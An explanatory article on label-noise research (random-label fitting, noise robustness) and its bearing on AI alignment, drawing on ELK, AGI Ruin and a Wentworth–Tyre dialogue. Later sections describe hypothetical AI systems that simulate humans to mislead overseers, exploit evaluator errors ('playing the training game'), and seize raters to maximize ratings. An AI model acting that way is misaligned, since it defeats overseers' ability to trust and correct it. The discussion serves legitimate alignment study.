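# Random labels, annotation errors and whether neural networks learn their evaluators' mistakes

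## The random-label experiments and the question they raise

People, or programs that people wrote, give a neural network answers to learn from or grade the answers it produces, and training adjusts the network to match these judgments better. Some of the judgments are wrong. A photograph of a cat may be labeled "dog", and a grader may pass a proof with a gap. A network trained on such data might repeat the graders' mistakes, or it might do what the graders meant. Which of these happens matters to anyone who trains a model on human judgments, especially in AI alignment, the research field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

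Much of the argument starts from an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on random labels and the classifiers fitted nearly all of them. The result looks like stronger evidence than it is for literal loss optimization, the claim that training ends at whatever scores best on the training objective as written, even where the labels are wrong. Explaining why requires defining some terms first.

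### Labels, losses and rewards

In supervised learning, every training example has a label, the answer the network should give. The network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled class. The loss on an example is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3 on every example, whatever the labels are.

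The loss is calculated from the label, whether or not the label is correct. Suppose that a picture of a dog is labeled "airplane", and that the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and "airplane" 0.01. The loss on that picture is 4.6, and it falls only if the network gives "airplane" a higher probability. This label is an evaluator error because it differs from the intended target, which is what the people who set up the training wanted the network to learn. Researchers call wrong labels in a training set "label noise", whatever their cause.

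Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. This method computes whether increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in those directions. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The engineer chooses the step size and similar settings, known as hyperparameters.

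Researchers also measure a network's error on test examples it never trained on, because a low training loss is of little use if the network fails on new data. In their survey of the theory, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) define the generalization error as the difference between the loss on the training set and the expected loss on new data. A network that gets a training example right only because that example was in the training set has memorized it. If it fits every training label exactly, including any wrong ones, it interpolates the data.

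Large language models go through further stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so the labels come from the text itself. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller dataset, often one that people wrote or graded for the purpose. Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards instead of labels. A person, a program or another model assigns a reward to each response the model produces, and training makes highly rewarded responses more probable. A program or model that scores responses as right or wrong is called a verifier. Evaluator errors can enter through the labels or the rewards. The 2016 experiment concerns the simplest case, supervised learning from scratch.

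### What Zhang and colleagues did

The method comes from statistics, where researchers scramble part of a dataset to see whether a result still holds. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network architecture on the original training data and on a copy in which they had replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible classes. They drew the random labels once and kept them fixed, so a dog labelled "airplane" in the first epoch was still labelled "airplane" in the last. If the labels had changed between epochs, the network would have had nothing stable to memorize.

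They used two standard photo datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), and multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in assumptions about images. They set the hyperparameters for the true labels and kept them the same for the random ones. The table gives the results without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, which are common techniques for discouraging memorization.

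| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, trained on true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
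| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks in the last column had learned nothing that helped them classify new pictures, but they gave the assigned label for essentially every picture in the training set.

ImageNet was a harder test because it has over a million images and a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. A full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% accuracy on the test images, where chance is 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not tune this run and thought that some tuning would probably have brought training accuracy to 100%. They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Both are regularizers, meant to keep a network from fitting its training set too closely, but the network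 still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

Weight decay, a mild penalty, kept a network from fitting random labels in at least one case. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the perceptrons fitted the random labels at or above 99% with weight decay on, but AlexNet failed to converge, even though it reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues report the case without pursuing it. Data augmentation, which shows the network a freshly cropped, flipped or rotated version of each picture in every epoch, slowed Inception down, but after a change to one decay setting and more epochs, Inception still reached over 99% on the random labels.

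They also changed the images, either by applying the same random rearrangement of pixels to all of them, by applying a different rearrangement to each, or by replacing them with random noise of matching mean and variance. The networks fitted all three versions. Inception began to fit the noise images sooner than natural images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because natural images of the same kind of object resemble one another, which makes it harder for a network to give them unrelated labels.

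The variant with partly corrupted labels is closest to ordinary label noise. It replaced each label with a random class with probability *p*, for values of *p* from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level. Test error rose steadily with *p* and reached 90%, the error of guessing, only as *p* approached 1. At intermediate levels, the networks therefore fitted many wrong labels and still classified many new pictures correctly. Later experiments give better evidence on how far the fitted errors spread to new inputs.

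Training on random labels took longer, though Zhang and colleagues put the increase at only "a small constant factor". Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and counted the epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy. Their curves, extrapolated to a very large training set, level off at about 10 epochs for true labels and 35 for random ones. Each point comes from a single run, so the ratio of three or so is rough. They also found that networks of many widths could fit true labels, while random labels needed wider networks as the training set grew. The 2016 networks were too large to meet this limit.

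### Why any labels can be fitted

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any desired outputs on any *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each, which makes their experimental result less mysterious.

The construction first projects every input onto a single direction, chosen so that no two inputs land on the same value, and sorts the inputs so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. This takes *d* weights. The network has *n* hidden units, each of which outputs zero for inputs below its threshold and increases linearly above it. The first threshold is just below x₁, the second is between x₁ and x₂, and so on. The first input therefore activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units, so the output weights can be set in order. The first weight makes the output correct on the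 first input. The second corrects the output on the second input without changing it on the first, where the second unit outputs zero. After *n* steps every input has its label. The thresholds and output weights account for the remaining 2*n* parameters.

For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in the experiment, the formula gives 102,352 weights. Every network in the table has more than ten times as many. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The experiments were needed to show that gradient descent finds them in networks of ordinary design.

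### What the result was meant to show

The paper was aimed at statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that tries to explain why a model fitted to some data works on other data. A traditional explanation is that the model comes from a limited family. If the family is too poor to fit just anything, then a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be an accident. One measure of a family's richness is its Rademacher complexity:

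$$R = \underset{\sigma}{\text{average}}\;\; \underset{h}{\text{max}}\;\; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \cdots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

The measure is calculated by tossing a coin for each of the *n* training inputs to set σᵢ to +1 or −1, finding the function *h* in the family that agrees best with the tosses, and averaging that agreement over many rounds. This is nearly the random-label experiment. Since the networks fit random labels perfectly, the measure should be close to its maximum of 1, and a guarantee based on it then gives no useful bound. The same is true of guarantees based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. A third approach, uniform stability, measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example is replaced. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a network trained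 on true labels from one trained on random ones, although only the first generalizes.

Regularization also explained little of the networks' ability to generalize. Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization "is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalization error.

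Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a republication with a survey of later work, write that they offer no new theory of generalization, only experiments that test the existing ones. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, write that, as a result, training performance could tell us "nothing at all" about test performance. Others think even Zhang and colleagues' title goes too far. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), frameworks that are decades old can account for much of this behaviour, and the key idea is a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions over others that rules none of them out. This dispute is about generalization bounds. The labels in the experiment came from a random number generator,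 not from an evaluator making mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about alignment.

### Capacity and tendency

The basic finding has held up on newer networks and in more realistic conditions. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) trained the convolutional network ResNet18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% to 60% of which had wrong labels. They used weight decay, random cropping and flipping, as is normal in practice. Over 100 epochs, training accuracy on the given labels came close to perfect at every noise level. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose at first, but ended lower the more wrong labels there were. Bathula and Joshi also measured the effective number of directions over which the gradients from individual examples spread in the network's last layer. This number peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% of them wrong. They interpret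 this as a sign that gradients from correctly labelled examples align along a few shared directions, while those from wrongly labelled examples scatter. In their account, as in others, the network learns the shared patterns first.

These runs establish capacity, meaning what a network and its training procedure can fit on some dataset. Zhang and colleagues use "effective capacity" in much this sense, for the set of models that the learning procedure can reach. The runs don't establish which models the procedure tends to reach on a given dataset. Zhang and colleagues touch on that question for linear models with more adjustable weights than examples, where infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly. Among these, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the setting with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. On MNIST, a collection of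 handwritten digits, such a fit had a test error of only 1.2%. But small weights turned out to be a poor guide to which fits generalize, because better preprocessing raised the size of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error.

Random labels are a special case because recognizing what the images show doesn't help a network predict them. On CIFAR-10 with fully random labels, even a network that recognizes every dog and airplane can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the ten classes, which gives a loss of 2.3, and practically the only way to get lower is to memorize. If 20% of the labels are wrong, as in the mildest of Bathula and Joshi's noisy runs, a network that recognizes every class can reach an average loss of about 0.94 without memorizing any images, by giving the true class a probability of 0.8 and dividing the rest among the other nine. With 60%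 wrong, the same strategy, with a probability of 0.4 on the true class, reaches about 2.0. In both cases, learning the true classes lowers the loss, and memorizing the wrong labels would lower it further.

A network can still memorize individual examples when there is a true pattern to learn. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with correct class labels retained so much detail about individual training pictures that a single added layer could predict about 70% of the random labels assigned to them. The same test failed on an untrained network. The random-label experiments show that a network can fit wrong labels when it has no other way to lower the loss, but not what it does with wrong labels when it can also learn a true pattern.

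## The view that training reproduces the evaluator, mistakes included

If evaluators keep making the same kind of mistake, a network can learn that pattern like any other. On this view, a network that trains long enough on human judgments ends up predicting the people who made them, including their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version in 2022 as point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that "the best predictive explanation for human answers is one that predicts the systematic errors". He argued that a system that faithfully learns from their feedback therefore learns a distorted description of what humans prefer.

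A systematic error depends on some feature of the input or the response, so anyone who knows the feature can predict it. Nobody can predict a random error, such as a slip of the mouse, even knowing the input and the right answer. Tyre and Wentworth's *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) is a dialogue about Yudkowsky's point 20. One commenter on it gives social desirability bias, people's habit of giving the answer that makes them look good, as an example of what Yudkowsky means. The commenter thinks that most people, if asked how much we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukemia, will say there is no limit. No health service could run on that answer, yet a network that predicts the replies well will give it. The commenter cites no survey, but the example shows why hiring more raters wouldn't help if most of them share the bias.

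### Why the lowest loss copies the labeller

The argument has a mathematical core, which needs only the cross-entropy loss and an unlimited supply of labels. Take one input *x*, and let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the evaluators give it the label *y*. If they always agree, *q* is 1 for a single label; if they disagree, or change their minds, it is spread over several. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the network gives to *y*. Averaged over very many labels for *x*, the loss is

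$$L(p) = -\sum_y q(y)\,\ln p(y)$$

A network that outputs exactly the evaluators' probabilities has the loss *L*(*q*). The difference between the two is

$$L(p) - L(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

This difference is never negative. For any positive number *t*, ln *t* is at most *t* − 1, and the two are equal only when *t* is 1. Setting *t* to *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), multiplying by *q*(*y*) and adding up over the labels that the evaluators use gives

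$$\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y) - \sum_y q(y) \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

Reversing the sign of the left-hand side gives the difference in losses, which must therefore be zero or more. It is zero only if *p* equals *q* for every label, so the network with the lowest possible loss reproduces the labeller's distribution of labels for each input. The correct answer does not appear in the formula, and it affects the result only through the labels the evaluators give.

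Suppose graders mark answers as good or bad and are always right on 70% of them. The other 30% are long, wrong answers, and the graders mark 80% of these as good, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. A network that always predicts the true verdict matches the graders on the 70% and on a fifth of the 30%, or 76% of all answers. A network that predicts "good" for the long, wrong answers and the true verdict for the rest matches the graders on four fifths of the 30% instead, or 94% of all answers.

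| What the network predicts | Agreement with the graders' marks | Agreement with the truth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true verdict, with 76% confidence on every item | 76% | 100% | 0.55 |
| The graders' marks, with 80% confidence in "good" on long wrong answers | 94% | 70% | 0.15 |

If the first network is equally sure of every verdict, it does best with a confidence of 76%. It could lower its loss to 0.21 by being certain on the easy items and undecided on the long wrong answers. No network can reach a lower loss, such as 0.15, without giving the wrong mark more than half the probability. The second network is a worse judge than the graders who trained it. It is right about 70% of the items and they were right about 76%, because it always predicts their usual mark, whereas they sometimes caught the mistake.

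If the same graders still got 24% of all marks wrong, but at random, the labeller's distribution would give the true verdict a probability of 0.76 on every item. The best prediction of their marks would then be the true verdict, and the first row of the table would describe the lowest possible loss. An overall error rate of 24% is therefore compatible with either result. Even a systematic error changes which verdict the network rates as more likely only where it affects more than half of the marks. If the graders passed 40% of the long wrong answers, the network would still rate them as bad, but with only 60% confidence.

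Yudkowsky's phrase "compactly describable" matters because real training sets are finite, while the derivation assumes unlimited data. A network can learn a rule as short as "long answers usually pass" from a modest number of examples. In the invented case above, that rule is also easier to learn than the truth, since a network can count words without working out whether an argument is sound. Learning an error that took a thousand separate conditions to describe would still lower the loss, but it would require far more data.

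### What random labels add

When each input appears only once in a finite training set, a network reaches the lowest loss on that set by giving every assigned label a probability of 1, whether the label is correct, systematically wrong or the result of an accidental click. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks of ordinary size can get very close to this even when the labels have nothing to do with the images. This rules out one way the view could have been wrong, because it shows that networks have the capacity to copy an evaluator's mistakes, even those that don't follow from what a picture shows.

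But the random-label experiment does not show that networks tend to learn the evaluator's answer rather than the true one. A network large enough to copy a biased grader is usually large enough to learn the truth too, and its size doesn't determine which it learns. The networks trained on random labels had no true rule to learn instead, so they could fit the labels only by memorizing each one. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a different process, in which the network learns a rule behind the evaluator's errors and applies it to inputs that no evaluator has marked.

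### Honest reporters and human simulators

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has worked on this choice since his 2015 essay on two kinds of generalization. Suppose people label videos by what they show, and an AI system learns from their labels. One kind of system predicts which label a person would give. Another works out what is in the video, much as a person's brain does, and gives the label that fits. The two agree on ordinary videos but differ on one that contains no apple, only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple". If people would take the money, the first system answers "apple", while the second finds only text.

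According to Christiano's essay, which system training produces depends on what counts as simple. A search for the shortest program would tend to find one that models the person, since a short program can run long enough to simulate a whole human being. A search for the smallest circuit has to limit computation, and looking for the apple takes less computation than modelling the person. Neural networks do a fixed amount of computation for each word or image they process, which seems to favour looking for the apple. This is less reassuring for language models, which have already learned a great deal about how people write and respond before anyone trains them on ratings.

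Christiano later applied the distinction to question answering. The simplest plan for getting an honest AI is to train it on questions that people can answer confidently, then ask it harder ones. The system might learn the "intended policy" of answering honestly to the best of its ability, or the "instrumental policy" of predicting what a human would say and saying that. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he writes that he has avoided this plan largely because he is "scared that it will learn the instrumental policy". As he understands it, many optimists expect to find a way to make sufficiently smart models report their beliefs honestly, while he fears that the models will learn to game the loss.

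*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the worry into a technical problem, usually called ELK. It describes an imagined AI with a predictor, which forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and a planning algorithm, which looks for actions with good-looking forecasts. Some of these forecasts look good only because the actions tamper with the cameras. In the report's running example, the system guards a diamond, and a thief might leave a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The predictor's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, because that information helps it forecast the footage, but the people watching see nothing wrong.

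Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions about what the predictor has inferred. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to know the answers. A reporter that passes on what the predictor's state contains is a "direct translator". *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for solutions, describes the alternative, the "human simulator", which translates only the observations, such as the footage, into human terms and infers the rest as a human would. Asked about the diamond after a well-disguised theft, it answers that the diamond is safe, because a person looking at the same footage would think so.

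If every training answer is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to expect one over the other. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains to lay readers that telling the truth and telling questioners what they believe are then equally good strategies. If a few training answers are wrong because footage disguising a theft fooled the people answering, the human simulator reproduces those errors and the direct translator does not, so the human simulator has the lower loss. The deceptive footage plays the same role here as the long answers in the grader example.

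Even with the mistakes removed, the human simulator might be the easier reporter to learn. If the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, direct translation might take much more computation than a good model of human reasoning. Contestants proposed ways to penalize the human simulator, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to several of them. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the grounds that a human simulator ignores much of what the predictor has inferred. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. It then answers as if that situation were real, which makes its answers vary more without making them more honest.

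These counterexamples come from a worst-case method. A proposal fails if critics can describe any plausible way for training to produce the human simulator, however unlikely that may be in practice. Christiano says he wants to find "the simplest hard case" before he concludes that the whole problem is hard. So the ELK work shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce a dishonest one.

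### How wrong the ratings have to be

Eli Tyre began the dialogue because he could not see why point 20 was fatal. He accepted that an AI that learns from raters with predictable biases will be wrong in some places, and that people will lose something of value there, but he asked why ratings that are "a little off, in a predictable direction" should lead to catastrophe.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed that ratings which are only a little off would be harmless. In his view "bias" is a misleading word, because in many situations human ratings are nowhere near what people want. An approximation is safe if it is approximately right everywhere. Part of this can be proved with the definition of an approximation that Tyre offers, in which a rating never differs from the true value by more than some constant *C*. Call the true value of a response *v* and its rating *r*. Let *a* be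 the response with the highest rating and *b* the one that is truly best. Then

$$v(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - C \;\ge\; r(b) - C \;\ge\; v(b) - 2C$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because *a* has the highest rating. So if ratings run from 0 to 100 and are never off by more than 3 points, the top-rated response is at most 6 points worse than the best one, however hard the AI searches.

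The guarantee disappears if the ratings are only accurate on average. Suppose that one response in a million is worthless but gets a rating of 100. These responses add about 0.0001 to the average error, too little for an audit of the ratings to detect. An AI that generates ten responses and keeps the highest-rated one has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of generating one of them. An AI that searches through ten million will find about ten, and their ratings will put them at the top. Ratings that are adequate for the first AI will therefore lead the second to choose a worthless response.

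Tyre was not wholly satisfied. He said that at the age of 20 he had decided to read as many pages per day as he could, and had drifted towards lighter books that were quicker to read. It seemed odd to him to call this a measure failing in an unfamiliar region, since light books are ordinary. But the example fits the inequality, because page counts tracked what he cared about across the books he used to choose and were far off for a kind of book he had seldom chosen before he started counting. Tyre did accept the main point, that the danger lies in ratings that "swing wildly" from the truth in some places.

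Another commenter on the dialogue pointed out that ratings don't have to be accurate everywhere. If a rating is the true value plus an independent error, and extremely high true values are more common than extremely large errors, then selecting very hard for high ratings still selects for high true value. The commenter had proved results of this kind with Drake Thomas. Someone replied that when ratings fail badly, they may have no more than a coincidental connection with true value outside the training data, so the error is far from independent. The first commenter agreed that independence was probably the weakest assumption in the work.

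### From predicting ratings to pursuing them

So far the argument has been about a network that predicts labels. Yudkowsky and Wentworth worry more about AI systems that act, and for these the argument needs a further step. In point 20, Yudkowsky writes that people die if an AI perfectly learns and perfectly maximizes whatever produces the ratings. He does not claim that training normally yields such an AI. In point 16 of the MIRI list he denies that training on an exact loss makes minimizing that loss the AI's goal, and he cites human evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. He is arguing in point 20 that getting an AI to pursue its reward would not be safe even if someone managed it.

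Wentworth does expect something close to that. He thinks an AI will learn a roughly human concept of happiness, for example, without any labels, because the concept is useful for predicting the world. But he doubts that ratings would make the AI pursue happiness. The AI would also learn to predict the rating process. Whenever the highest-rated action in training isn't the one that makes people happiest, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so training strengthens that tendency. His everyday example is a day at a theme park that someone spends almost entirely in queues but remembers mostly for the rides. An AI trained on the visitor's ratings would aim at good memories. Wentworth suggests that a much more powerful AI with the same kind of aim might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button.

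Tyre objected that training would punish this behaviour, because raters who saw an AI seize people in a simulation would give it terrible ratings. Wentworth answered that an AI with an accurate model of its training would avoid seizing simulated people because the real raters outside would mark it down. Once it had access to the real raters, the same reasoning would favour seizing them. The AI in this story only has to pursue high ratings in both places, and doesn't need to lie or plan for its release.

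Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called a similar possibility "playing the training game". A model does this if it works out how it is trained and evaluated, then does whatever scores best, including exploiting the evaluators' mistakes when they won't notice. Such a model looks well behaved as long as good behaviour scores best, so a good record in training is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

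Tyre's remaining doubt was about the order in which an AI learns things. Early in training, he argued, it has no detailed model of the raters, and a rule such as "don't hurt people" is much easier to find. By the time it could predict the raters in detail, the simpler rule might already be part of what it pursues. He also noticed that his hope required the AI to generalize only so far. An AI that learns not to stab or shoot people must extend this to a general respect for people's bodies, or it will find a way to hurt them that nobody thought to rate. But it must not generalize as far as the most accurate explanation of all its ratings, which is the rating process itself.

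Wentworth answered that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it plans with a model of the world instead of relying on fixed habits, so the simpler rules would matter less and less. Tyre replied that GPT-4 was already fairly general and looked to him more like a collection of overlapping habits. Neither had direct evidence of what happens inside such a model. Wentworth also allowed that the outcome depends on whether an AI becomes very capable during training or only after its release. He accepted that point 20 by itself is compatible with an AI that learns the intended concept from labelled examples and works.

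In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra says she found it hard to name realistic near-term experiments that would change her mind by much. She thought the models of the time lacked the creativity and the understanding of their own situation needed to play the training game, so their good behaviour was only weak evidence for or against her view.

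## The view that networks learn shared patterns and random errors cancel

Tyre's guess that a network picks up simple rules before it can model its raters in detail resembles an older finding about label noise. Bathula and Joshi inferred from their runs that correctly labelled examples push a network's weights in shared directions, while a dog labelled "airplane" and another labelled "frog" push them in unrelated directions. Gradient descent averages the pushes over a batch, so those from scattered mistakes mostly cancel. On this view, a network learns best what many examples share, and an evaluator's accidental mistakes have little effect on how it treats new inputs.

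### How training on real data differs from training on noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, accepted that networks can fit random labels and asked whether they fit real data in the same way. They began by defining effective capacity. A learning algorithm, in their sense, is a network together with its training procedure, for example a particular architecture trained for 100 epochs with a step size of 0.01. The effective capacity of an algorithm 𝒜 is

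$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \{\,h \mid \text{there is a dataset } \mathcal{D} \text{ such that } h \in \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})\,\}$$

Here 𝒜(𝒟) is the set of functions that the algorithm can reach on the dataset 𝒟. It is a set because training is partly random. A function *h* belongs to the effective capacity if at least one dataset can lead training to it. The random-label runs show that the effective capacity is very large, but which function training reaches on ordinary photographs depends on the dataset.

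Arpit and colleagues trained perceptrons on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They compared training on the real data with training on versions that had random labels, or random noise instead of images.

A network that stores each example separately should find them all about equally hard, while one that uses patterns should find typical examples easier than unusual ones. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron for one epoch, repeated this 100 times with new starting weights and a new example order, and counted how often the network got each of 1,000 examples wrong. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On noise images, the error counts differed no more than they would by chance if the network were equally likely to get each example wrong. The counts for real images with random labels varied a little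 more than that, which suggests that the network was still using some features that the images shared.

Another test measured how much a slight change to one earlier training example would have changed the network's later loss. Only a minority of examples had a large influence when the data were real, but nearly all did when the data were random. This is what one would expect if the network had to store every random example separately but could learn a real pattern from many interchangeable ones. The network had only two layers of 16 units and trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits.

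Training time supported the same conclusion. As the training set grew, the number of epochs needed to fit it perfectly rose much faster when some of the images were noise, because a new real example mostly repeats what the network has already learned. The results on network size were mixed. When noise was added to MNIST, a larger network was needed to reach the best accuracy on held-out digits. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a large network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real examples. But on CIFAR-10 with random labels, they found no relationship between network size and held-out accuracy.

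### Simple patterns first

To study the order in which networks learn, Arpit and colleagues measured how complicated a network's function is. They called a picture a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for anyone to notice, could change the class the network predicts. If many pictures are critical samples, the boundaries between the network's classes run close to many of them, which is a sign of a complicated function. The share of critical samples rose during training and then levelled off, and it was higher for networks trained on noise.

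They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out, correctly labelled pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels. As the network fitted the rest, held-out accuracy fell and the share of critical pictures rose sharply. The network had first learned what the classes look like, then learned a more complicated function to fit individual wrong labels. Early stopping tries to take advantage of this order by ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum.

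Regularizers could also separate the two kinds of learning. Arpit and colleagues tried dropout, weight decay, several ways of adding noise, and dropout combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered slightly to fool it. They trained a separate network at each strength of each technique, on CIFAR-10 with real labels and again with random labels. Dropout did best, especially with adversarial training. It greatly reduced how many random labels the network fitted, with little loss of accuracy on real data. Arpit and colleagues describe this as slowing memorization, so a longer run might still fit the noise. That might reconcile their result with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose ImageNet network fitted 91% of random labels despite dropout and weight decay.

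The wrong labels in these experiments were assigned at random, so the network could only fit them one by one. The experiments support the view that networks learn shared patterns first, whether or not the patterns are true. They give no reason to think that a network would learn a systematic error as simple as "long answers usually pass" late in training.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

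The most striking evidence that random errors cancel comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). Earlier experiments had usually replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which both adds noise and removes good data. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correctly labelled examples, added α randomly labelled examples for each of them, and tested the networks on correctly labelled data. The table gives their results at the highest noise level they tried on each dataset, with the shares calculated from α and the number of classes.

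| Dataset | Network | Random labels per clean label (α) | Share of labels that are right | Share going to each wrong class | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | Convolutional, 4 layers | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 101 layers | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 18 layers | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70%, top five |

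The ImageNet figure is top-five accuracy, where an answer is correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. Larger networks usually tolerated label noise better. On MNIST with 100 random labels per clean one, a simple perceptron reached only about 40% accuracy. These results are from 2017, for image classifiers trained from scratch, and the exact figures would differ for current networks. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the best of four step sizes for each noise level, which may inflate the figures somewhat.

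The arithmetic makes the result less surprising. With ten classes and 20 random labels for every clean one, each class gets two of the random labels on average. The clean label adds one more to the right class, so out of every 21 labels for a kind of picture, the right class gets 3 and each wrong class gets 2. Although 86% of the labels are wrong, the right label is still the most common one.

A network with the lowest possible loss would give the right class a probability of 3/21, or about 14%, and each wrong class 2/21, or about 10%. These probabilities would match the labellers' answers exactly, mistakes included, but the network's top answer would always be right. The result is therefore compatible with the mathematics of the previous section. The mistakes don't affect the score because Rolnick and colleagues count only the network's top answer. A system that drew its answers at random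 according to these probabilities, as language models often do, would be right one time in seven.

Rolnick and colleagues also show what happens to the loss. For *m* classes, the average loss with α random labels per clean one is proportional to

$$-\ln \hat{y}_{\text{true}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ln \hat{y}_k$$

where *ŷₖ* is the probability the network gives to class *k*. The first term is the ordinary loss with the correct label. The second comes from the random labels, and it is smallest when all classes have the same probability. It therefore makes the network less confident without favouring any particular wrong answer. Rolnick and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with this formula in place of noisy labels, which is equivalent to averaging over an infinitely large batch. Its accuracy did not fall as α rose. In real training the batches are finite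 and the noise cancels only approximately, so larger batches did better and the best step size fell as the noise increased.

This tolerance requires much more data. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty for each, so the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000. A rough calculation explains the increase if the network in effect takes a vote among *N* labels on similar pictures, with α random labels for each clean one. The right class leads each wrong one by *N*/(1 + α) votes on average, while chance differences between classes grow with the square root of *N*. To keep the lead safely larger than the chance differences, *N* has to grow in proportion to (1 + α)², so the number of clean labels, *N*/(1 + α), grows in proportion to 1 + α. Going from ten random labels to fifty multiplies 1 + α by 4.6,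 close to the fivefold increase that Rolnick and colleagues found. They describe the growth as slightly faster than linear.

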